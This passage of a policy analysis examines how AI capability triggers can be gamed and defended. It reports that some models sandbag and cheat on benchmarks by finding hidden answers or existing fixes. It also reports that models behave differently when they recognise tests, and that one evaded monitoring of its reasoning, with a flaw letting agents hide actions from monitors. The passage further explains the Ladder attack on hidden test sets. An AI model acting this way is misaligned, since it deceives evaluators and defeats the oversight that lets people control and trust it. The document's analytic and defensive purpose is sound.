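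The two sides disagree about how much a developer gains by testing several versions and keeping the best score. Singh and colleagues report two figures from their simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions and, elsewhere, about 50 points from 20. These imply standard deviations of roughly 65 and 27 points. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the variation arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. Part of the gap seems to exist because the simulation included real differences in quality between versions, while LMArena's estimate covers only luck, which disappears as new votes come in.

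Singh and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the real site. They entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena objected that the margins of error for the identical pair overlapped. That is a good reason not to treat the 17-point difference as meaningful, but a developer who can publish the higher score still gains four places.

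LMArena argued that private testing was open to every developer under a published policy, and that helping developers find their best model is good. The blogger Simon Willison thought its first response didn't address the main problem, that a developer can discard its low scores without anyone seeing them. LMArena later promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the model's score provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

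Even a version that really does better on the Arena may not be better elsewhere. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena conversations making up 0, 30 and 70 per cent of the training data. On 500 questions taken from the Arena, their win rates against a rival model rose from 23.5 to 42.7 and 49.9 per cent. The Arena data did not improve their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, which were 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent. LMArena pointed out that a language model had judged the answers to the 500 questions, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

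Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. But they agree that private testing took place and that it can raise a score at least temporarily.

### Reasons to score low

When a high score brings restrictions, a company can use the same method in reverse. Suppose it tests one model on ten separate sets of 200 weapons questions and reports only the lowest result. If the model's true score is 65 per cent, the reported score would be just under 60 on average and would not trigger the restrictions.

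A company could also get a low score by testing a restricted version of its model. Suppose a model's safeguards make it refuse a fifth of the weapons questions, and it answers 70 per cent of the rest correctly. It scores 56 per cent, but an attacker who gets round the safeguards has a model that scores about 70. An early version may also be weaker than the released one. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version. Having both reduces these two problems.

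There is little public evidence that developers have deliberately lowered dangerous-capability scores. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report mentions only as a possibility that people could instruct a model to underperform on such tests. The lack of documented cases is not very reassuring, because developers run many of these tests themselves and outsiders see only what the developers publish. Still, an incentive to score low is not evidence that any developer has acted on it.

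Testers can disagree about the same model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, goes through OpenAI's report on a successor to GPT-6 Astra. The new model did slightly worse than its predecessor on one group of OpenAI's biological tests and slightly better on a harder group. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. Two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

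These results may differ because the tasks differed, one team got better performance from the model, or the model behaved differently in some tests. OpenAI published the outside findings itself, which counts against the idea that it was hiding a high score. But a company that relied only on its own tests would have concluded that the model had made almost no progress in biology.

### When the model exploits the scoring

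A model can raise its score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software.

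METR normally counts these attempts as failures. For Sol, it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways. The last column shows how the results compare with the 32-hour critical level invented for the safety-margin example.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Compared with 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Probably below |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Probably above, but very uncertain |
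| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Far above |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains what these values would mean. At 11.3 hours, Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released months earlier, and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it could complete nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

All three values would fire the trigger in the earlier example, which was set at 4.7 hours to allow for errors and delays. A trigger set at 32 hours, without that margin, would fire under two methods but not under METR's usual one. Even under the usual method, 32 hours can't be ruled out, because the interval extends to 40 hours.

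Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't do the task honestly, which may be wrong if it took a shortcut only because one was available. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving those attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data from several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The highest value is also far above 16 hours, the limit up to which METR considers its tasks reliable.

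An audit by the software company Cursor shows how inaccurate these methods can be. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, but 63 per cent of its successes came from finding the existing fix in the project's history or on the web, according to the company's blog (Hyrax, 2026). Counting those successes as failures would have given a score of about 32 per cent. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model scored 73.0 per cent, so it could apparently solve most of the problems whose fixes it had looked up. The restrictions may also have blocked some legitimate research, in which case the true score would be a little higher.

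This suggests closing the loophole and repeating the test rather than arguing about how to count the cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis took the simpler step of dropping SWE-bench Pro after finding that models copied existing solutions.

How to score a run in which the model cheated also depends on what the test is meant to measure. A stolen answer reveals little about whether a model can do long research projects by itself. But if a company is worried about the model breaking out of its restrictions, the cheating is direct evidence of that danger, and counting the run as a failure would discard that evidence.

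METR considered none of its three values robust. It still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. The conclusion may well be correct, but expert judgement replaced the measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

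### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. This recognition may be explicit in the model's answer or written reasoning, or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activity.

The latest rates are high, though they measure different things. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and had another model rate each test conversation from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the tested model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a definite choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of conversations, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

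Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how OpenAI compared six models' reasoning in a safety test with their reasoning in similar situations from real use of its programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

Neo Research, an outside evaluator, reported in June 2026 that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also recognise evaluations, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the American level within a few months.

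These percentages can't be ranked against each other because Anthropic's 43 per cent covers only cases in which awareness seemed to influence a choice, while OpenAI's 57 to 83.7 per cent covers every mention of it. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that any claim about awareness should state the conditions, the number of cases and the scoring method.

How often a model recognizes that it is being tested also depends on how artificial the test looks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers replayed real conversations with a new model and found that it thought it was being tested about as often as in real use. The method works less well for agents, because a language model has to imitate the responses of the agent's tools, and any inconsistency can reveal the simulation.

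### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so a high rate of awareness does not by itself make the results wrong. Anthropic lets its models point out that they may be in a test, but wants them to act as though the consequences could be real. cheema complains that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader who learns that the awareness rate is 43 per cent doesn't know how to correct the test results.

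Researchers can edit a model's written reasoning to check whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in a 2025 study, which The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes. Removing statements that the model was being tested led to more covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, and adding them led to fewer. Training in the same study had cut covert actions from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. It had also made the models mention tests more often, so some of that improvement may not appear in ordinary use.

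Telling a model that it is being tested affects some models more than others. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that invited cheating, with and without a sentence stating that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.1's cheating from 57 to 53 per cent and Fable 5.2's from 34 to 7 per cent. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a finding that test awareness hardly matters for one model may not apply to its successor.

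Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. All six models in OpenAI's study respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The results varied with what the model thought the test was for. It succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8 per cent when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because it took the warnings for a trick.

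The study covered only six models and matched test cases to real ones only roughly. The researchers also did not assign the guesses at random, so harder cases may have prompted more wrong guesses. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. The test could therefore rank the models even though it overstated how often they ignored warnings. That overstatement would still matter for a trigger with a fixed threshold.

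### Looking for sandbagging

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters most for a dangerous-capability test if the model uses it to score low on purpose, or sandbag. According to Kumari, Anthropic's Risk Report says a model might sandbag because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it wants to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring.

Detection exercises have so far produced discouraging but limited results. GPT-6 Astra could already hide underperformance from OpenAI's monitors when testers pushed it to. OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi quotes it, found that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. According to thezvi, monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. These exercises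 measured whether a model can hide its behaviour when pushed to, so they don't show that it sandbags in ordinary tests.

GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on biological tests were flat, and thezvi's best explanation is that the model detected that it was being tested and underperformed, whether or not by conscious choice. Differences between the tests could also explain the scores, and nobody has published an experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations.

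A clean result from a detection exercise may also be weak evidence. Suppose 10 per cent of models sandbag, and an exercise catches 60 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. A model that passes still has a 4.5 per cent chance of sandbagging. METR makes a related point about Sol, whose cheating was easy to see. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because this suggests OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models showed much less of it, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection.

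### Which distortions cause misses and which cause false alarms

When a high capability score triggers restrictions, inflated scores cause false alarms and lowered scores cause misses.

| Distortion | Effect on the score | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Training on test items | Raises it | False alarm |
| Publishing only the highest of several results | Raises it | False alarm |
| Reporting only the lowest of several results | Lowers it | Miss |
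| Test cases that accept incomplete work | Raise it | False alarm |
| Test cases that reject correct work | Lower it | Miss |
| Weak elicitation, or an early or restricted version | Lowers it | Miss |
| Counting cheating as success | Raises it | False alarm |
| Counting cheating as failure | Lowers it if the model could have done the task honestly | Miss |
| Sandbagging | Lowers it | Miss |

The errors are reversed for a rule that restricts a model when its safety score is too low. A model that behaves better because it recognises the test causes a miss, and one that behaves worse because it misunderstands the test causes a false alarm.

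Most of the firm evidence concerns inflated scores, because leaderboards and coding benchmarks are public and many people can check them. Correcting only for inflation can make a trigger less accurate. Suppose a model scores 58 per cent on the weapons test, after gaining 6 points from questions that were in its training data and losing 10 to weak elicitation. Its correct score is 62, so the trigger should fire. If a regulator replaces the leaked questions but doesn't improve the elicitation, the score will fall to 52 and the regulator will be more confident that the model is safe.

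## Making a trigger costly to game

In the basic model of gaming, a developer lowers a score only if doing so costs less than the burden it avoids. A regulator can raise that cost by changing the test, the proxy or the penalties, or can change the rule so that a lower score avoids less of the burden. All of these defences have drawbacks, and researchers designed the best-understood ones to prevent artificially high scores rather than artificially low ones.

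### Private and refreshed questions

If the questions in a dangerous-capability test are private, a developer can't train its model to answer them, or to get exactly those questions wrong. But the questions are hard to keep private, because when outside testers run a model on the developer's servers, every question passes through the developer's systems. The testers can avoid this by running a copy on their own machines, but the developer must then trust them with the weights.

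Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from a leak. OpenAI did this when it built a second cyber test for Astra from newly disclosed flaws. But the new questions may be harder or easier, so a threshold of 60 per cent may no longer mark the same level of capability. Suppose several older models score 6 points lower on a new set of weapons questions than on the old set. A new model's score of 57 per cent then corresponds to about 63 per cent on the old set, and the trigger should fire. Testers therefore have to keep older models available and rerun them on each new set.

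Private questions are also harder to check for faults. OpenAI could find faults in more than a quarter of SWE-bench Pro's tasks because those tasks were public. Similar faults in a private weapons test might go unnoticed for years unless outside experts review it in confidence. Keeping questions private does little to prevent sandbagging, since a model can recognise a weapons question it has never seen.

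### How repeated scores reveal hidden answers

A developer who can submit answers many times can learn about a hidden test without seeing the answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on machine learning competitions, in which entrants send in lists of answers and receive a score for each list. The attacker needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit many lists of random yes-or-no answers.
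2. Keep the lists that get at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, choose the answer that most of the kept lists give.

On a test of 200 questions, the kept lists average about 53 per cent correct, only slightly better than chance, but the vote adds up these small advantages. After 200 submissions, the attacker has about 100 lists, and their majority answers are about 71 per cent correct. On new questions, the attacker would score only 50 per cent. The false gain grows roughly with √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of hidden questions.

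Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, limited how often entrants could submit and rounded scores to five decimal places. The rounding gave no protection, because the attack works as long as the error in the reported scores is below about 1/√*n* on a test of *n* questions, or about 7 percentage points for 200 questions.

Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. If the margin is 5 points and the previous best is 60 per cent, an entrant who scores 63 sees 60 again. One who scores 66 sees 65, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest 5. Entrants can see only about 20 improvements however often they submit, so they can't accumulate hundreds of small gains from luck. On a large test, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 increases the possible false gain on an ordinary leaderboard about tenfold, but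 increases the Ladder's error bound by about a quarter.

The guarantee still requires a large test. Under Blum and Hardt's formula, a test needs more than 4,000 questions to keep the error within 20 points over 100 submissions with 95 per cent confidence, so a weapons test with 200 questions gets no useful guarantee.

The Ladder did better in practice than this worst case suggests. Blum and Hardt attacked a simulated competition that used 4,000 hidden labels to calculate leaderboard scores and held back another 8,000. Kaggle's method gave a strongly inflated score to a submission that was no better than random on the other 8,000, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions from 200 Kaggle teams, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle did, so the protection did little harm to honest entrants. These tests used a version of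 the Ladder that Blum and Hardt describe as a heuristic. It sets the margin from the data, at one standard error of the difference between two submissions.

An entrant with several accounts can weaken the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A regulator would therefore have to count submissions from a developer's subsidiaries and partners as the developer's own.

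*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) solves the broader problem of how an analyst working with one dataset can check many findings against a second, hidden one, called a holdout. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares each result on the two datasets. If the results are close, the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, the analyst receives the holdout result with random noise added. The method comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics without revealing any individual's record. No single item in the holdout affects the answer much, so the analyst can't tune a result to that item.

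According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of checks this method allows can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of findings that fail the check grows no faster than the square of that size. Doubling the holdout therefore allows roughly four times as many failures before the organiser needs new data.

Dwork and colleagues' second algorithm can answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy is above a certain value. Ten yes-or-no answers can form at most 1,024 different sequences, while ten scores from a 200-question test can form more than 10²³. The algorithm is safe because fewer possible sequences let a developer learn less about the hidden items. Reporting only whether a trigger fired limits what a developer can learn in the same way.

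### Why these limits don't stop low scores

Both methods limit the gap between a model's score on the hidden questions and the score it would get on new questions of the same kind. A developer who tunes a model to the hidden questions widens this gap. A model that sandbags (deliberately underperforms) does badly on new questions too, so there is no gap to limit. Its score correctly describes how it behaves on such tests but understates what it can do.

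The Ladder also guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far. A competition organiser can ignore a low-scoring submission, but on a weapons test a low score may be what keeps a model from setting off the trigger. Reversing the Ladder, so that it publishes only clearly lower scores, would limit the benefit of tuning a model to fail particular questions, but not the benefit of making it fail all weapons questions.

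Such a developer can learn even from a yes-or-no result whether the score is low enough. It can weaken the model's answers a little at a time, resubmitting until the trigger no longer fires. To prevent this, a regulator could record every official run and use each model's highest score, so that repeated testing can't lower the result. This would cause more false alarms. If one run has a standard error of 3.5 points, the highest of ten independent runs is about 5 points too high on average. A developer that has changed its model and wants a new result should have to explain the change, and testers should check that the change also reduced the model's help on a harmless stand-in task.

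### Several proxies joined by "or"

A trigger can also fire when any one of several proxies crosses its threshold. Suppose two proxies each miss 30 per cent of dangerous models and raise false alarms for 10 per cent of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the combined rule misses only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of dangerous models, but it raises false alarms for 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19 per cent of harmless ones.

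Part of this improvement comes simply from acting more often. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, lowering one proxy's threshold until it raises 19 per cent false alarms would reduce its misses to about 18 per cent. The second proxy is responsible for the rest of the fall, from 18 to 9 per cent, and shared errors can remove it:

| How the two proxies' errors are related | Misses | False alarms |
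|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9% | 19% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Identical | 30% | 10% |
| Same misses, independent false alarms | 30% | 19% |

In the last case, the second proxy only adds false alarms.

Sandbagging is a likely source of shared misses. Suppose 20 per cent of dangerous models underperform on every test they recognise, and each proxy misses 12.5 per cent of the rest, so that each again misses 30 per cent in total. Together the two proxies still miss about 21 per cent, and even a hundred similar tests would miss at least 20 per cent. A regulator should therefore look for proxies that fail in different ways, such as a set of questions and an experiment in which people attempt a task with the model's help. Two multiple-choice tests are a poor pair because Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same format tend to rank models similarly.

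An "or" rule also raises the cost of gaming, because the developer has to lower every score that is above its threshold. If the trigger would cost the developer $30 million and each of two scores costs $2 million a point to lower separately, gaming is profitable only for models up to 7.5 points above the threshold on both, compared with 15 points if there were one score. The advantage disappears if one change lowers both scores, such as training the model to refuse all questions about biology. An "and" rule lets the developer avoid the trigger by lowering just one measure, as Nvidia did under the first American export rule on AI chips.

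### Graded duties

Splitting a burden into steps makes gaming less profitable, and raising the burden gradually can remove the profit entirely. In the earlier example, developers could lower a score for $2 million a point to avoid a $30 million burden at the critical level of 100. If the duties instead begin at 84 and rise evenly until they cost $30 million at 100, lowering the score by one point saves at most $1.9 million. That is less than it costs, so nobody gains by gaming, and developers of dangerous models still bear the full duties.

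Under graded duties, developers whose harmless models score between 84 and 100 would spend about $240 million in total, assuming one developer per point. A sharp threshold of 85 would have led them to spend a similar amount, $225 million, on lowering their scores. But under graded duties they would spend the money on testing and security, which have some value even for harmless models.

A regulator can grade duties such as the amount of testing, the level of security or the number of users with access, but publishing a model's weights is all or nothing. IFP, a policy institute, proposes a rule for automated AI research that avoids an abrupt stop. If a company crosses a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the risky research to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. How much computing power the company moves would depend on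 how serious the risk is.

The graded rule doesn't deter a company that can lower its score for $1 million a point, because each point still saves it $1.9 million. Deterring that company would require spreading the increase in duties over more than 30 points, which would burden a larger number of harmless models. The test also has to be accurate across the whole range, so its designers can't concentrate the questions near one threshold.

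### Random and secret thresholds

A random threshold creates a similar incentive without dividing the duties. Suppose the regulator draws the threshold between 84 and 100 after the test, with every value equally likely. Within that range, lowering the score by one point reduces the chance of paying $30 million by one in sixteen, which is worth about $1.9 million. Every model that scores 100 or more triggers the rule, but a harmless model that scores 92 also has a 50 per cent chance of triggering it.

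A fixed but secret threshold offers weaker protection. A developer who knows only that the threshold lies somewhere in a 16-point range can find it to within one point in four tests, by trying the middle of the remaining range each time. Officials may also leak the threshold.

The main objection to secret thresholds is that people can't plan for or contest a rule they can't see. A company may need months to build safeguards, so it has to know in advance whether it will need them. If it suspects a mistake, it can't show that the regulator applied the threshold wrongly. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials moved the threshold to help a particular company. A random threshold partly avoids these problems, because the regulator can publish the range and hold the draw in public. But two companies with the same score could get different results by luck, which courts and the public may find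 hard to accept.

It seems better to publish the threshold but make the inspection unpredictable, so that the trigger is harder to game. A developer would know that a score of 60 per cent triggers safeguards, but not which questions inspectors will ask, which version of the model they will test or when they will come.

### Proxies that are expensive to depress

A developer can train a model to fail 200 weapons questions without customers noticing, but making the model generally worse at programming or science would lose sales. If each point lost on a broad test of ability costs $10 million in sales, it is worth giving up at most 3 points to avoid a $30 million burden. Pretraining loss is similarly costly to game.

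However, these broad measures, like the ECI, can miss a dangerous specialised model. An "or" rule that combines a broad measure with a specific test can cover this case, but the specific test is still easy to game for models below the broad threshold.

The rules for counting also affect how hard a trigger is to game. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) discusses how to count compute so as to limit gaming without discouraging responsible risk management. These aims can conflict. If safety training counts towards a compute limit, a developer near the limit can stay under it by doing less of that training. If safety training is exempt, the developer can describe ordinary training as safety work, and only someone who can inspect the records can tell the difference.

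### Audits and penalties

Auditors deter gaming when

(chance of detection) × (penalty) > gain.

The chance of detection has to include the chance that the regulator can prove its case. Suppose a regulator audits one test in ten and an audit uncovers gaming half the time. The chance of detection is then 5 per cent, so if gaming saves $30 million, the penalty has to exceed $600 million to deter it.

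Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the comparison looks like this:

| Law | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed if gaming gains $30 million | If gaming gains $500 million |
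|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $600 million | 5% | 83% |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Impossible | Impossible |

The European fine could deter developers from gaming a trigger to save the cost of some safeguards, but probably not from gaming it to protect months of revenue from a major model. It deters small developers less, because their maximum fine of €15 million can't outweigh a gain of $30 million even if detection is certain. The Californian fine would outweigh the smaller gain only after more than 30 proven violations. The table uses the highest possible fines, and actual ones may be much lower.

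Neither law sets a dangerous-capability score that triggers a fine. California can fine a company for gaming a test only if doing so breaches the company's own published framework or involves a misleading statement about risk. This gives companies a reason to promise little. The blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and worries that a company can make one submission for the law and another "for real".

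Besides fining a provider, the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost a large company far more than $600 million. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the penalty.

A California lawsuit shows another way to set penalties. In November 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and allegedly misleading statements about safety. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so one defendant would owe $30 million only after 12,000 violations. The attorney general also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

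Taking away the profits from gaming links the penalty to the gain, but doesn't deter gaming by itself. A company with a 20 per cent chance of being caught would keep its profits 80 per cent of the time, so the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain to make gaming unprofitable on average.

### Outside elicitation

Testers who don't benefit from a low score are more likely to try to get a high one. They can try different prompts and tools, or briefly train a copy of the model on similar questions. If a small amount of training raises the score sharply, the model may already have had the knowledge.

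How long testers keep trying affects what they find. In 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent but at first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers later combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. If they had stopped earlier, they would have reported that the flaws were harmless.

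Outside testing takes time and requires access to unreleased models. Its main weakness is that developers often choose the testers and can decline to invite them back. A regulator could assign testers instead and pay them from a fee that all developers share. It could also offer a bonus to any team that beats the developer's own score by a verified margin.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work within a company for long periods with access to its internal systems. They could find out, for example, whether the company ran a weapons test ten times and reported only the lowest score. If they raised the chance of detection from 5 to 50 per cent, the penalty needed to deter a $30 million gain would fall from $600 million to $60 million.

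In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic's arrangement began with six METR employees, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They have offices, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team works separately even from METR researchers who collaborate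 with Anthropic on other projects.

Other evaluators have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on biological and chemical weapons, has the lowest of three tiers of access and needs approval to publish. Even METR's stronger terms did not prevent Anthropic's extensive cuts to its November report.

OpenAI had already run a small pilot. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher for three weeks from 21 July. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, whose computers had to stay in the building. The researchers still found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could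 not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI reported fixing the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

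Apollo's terms show how a company can limit evaluators without a veto. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The blogger welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

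The main argument for restrictions is that evaluators could carry trade secrets to competitors, particularly if they work with several companies. But those secrets may include information about training methods that evaluators need to judge a risk. Both companies choose their own evaluators, so a regulator should not count on those evaluators to expose a gamed score. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators part of AI legislation. A law could prevent companies from withdrawing access after an embarrassing report.

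### Auditing the use of computing power

A regulator could limit what a company puts into research instead of measuring the resulting models. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable, and describes a four-step audit.

1. The company logs every job with its chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research jobs also need their code, datasets and links to any other jobs they started.
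2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, separates capabilities work from everything else and estimates how much computing power was idle. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
3. It publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate. It also describes around 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
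4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a company without a cap, 64 per cent of compute goes to capabilities research and another 2 per cent to customer conversations that the company later uses in training. Serving other customers takes 19 per cent. With a cap, capabilities work falls to 20 per cent and serving customers rises to 51 per cent.

The random sample makes large-scale mislabelling risky. If 10 per cent of the compute outside the capabilities category is really capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects has a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2 per cent is mislabelled, the chance is 45 per cent for one report but rises quickly over several. The company writes the project descriptions, so the auditor has to compare them with the code and logs.

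Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat. Two of their biggest worries are that companies could use outside computing power and mislabel capabilities work, because both can happen without deliberate lying. For example, researchers may honestly disagree about whether a project to make models follow instructions is safety work. Some customers' contracts also forbid storing conversations, so the log would contain no transcripts of the model's work for them.

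Compute structuring means splitting or altering jobs so that they escape a rule. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist think it can probably be detected using information that cloud providers could realistically collect. Such detection would help most against hidden work on rented chips.

Dean and Larsen argue that, with additional measures, auditors could hold the error to about 6 per cent even under significant adversarial pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, not a measured result. If it means 6 percentage points of total compute, a company that reports using 20 per cent for capabilities, the most the cap allows, could really be using 26 per cent, which is 30 per cent over the cap. That would still be far below the 66 per cent in the example without a cap, so the audit could confirm a large cut but not a small one.

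Dean and Larsen want companies to include the disclosures in their SB 53 frameworks at first, then move them to documents where false statements carry serious liability, such as financial reports. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves. The size of the penalty also supports the move, since $1 million is trivial next to the value of a large AI company's computing power.

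Supporters of compute caps and of capability thresholds disagree mainly about whether it is worse for a measure to be open to dispute or to be further from the risk. Amodei wants governments to be able to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers compute caps. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* acknowledges that a well-run system based on risk would be ideal, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but warns that subjective risk assessments leave more room for government incompetence or malice. A compute cap leaves less to dispute, but a company that finds more efficient training methods can obey it and still make rapid progress.

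## Training compute and the revision of outdated triggers

As algorithms improve, the models that fall under a fixed limit on training compute become more capable every year, even if all developers report their compute honestly. Such a change in the relation between a proxy and the quantity it stands for is usually called drift, and it can happen without any gaming.

### How to count compute

A common estimate of a language model's training compute, in arithmetical operations, is

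*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that work on each piece of text, and *D* is the number of pieces of text in the training run. Each parameter needs about two operations per piece to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how it should change. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces of text, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

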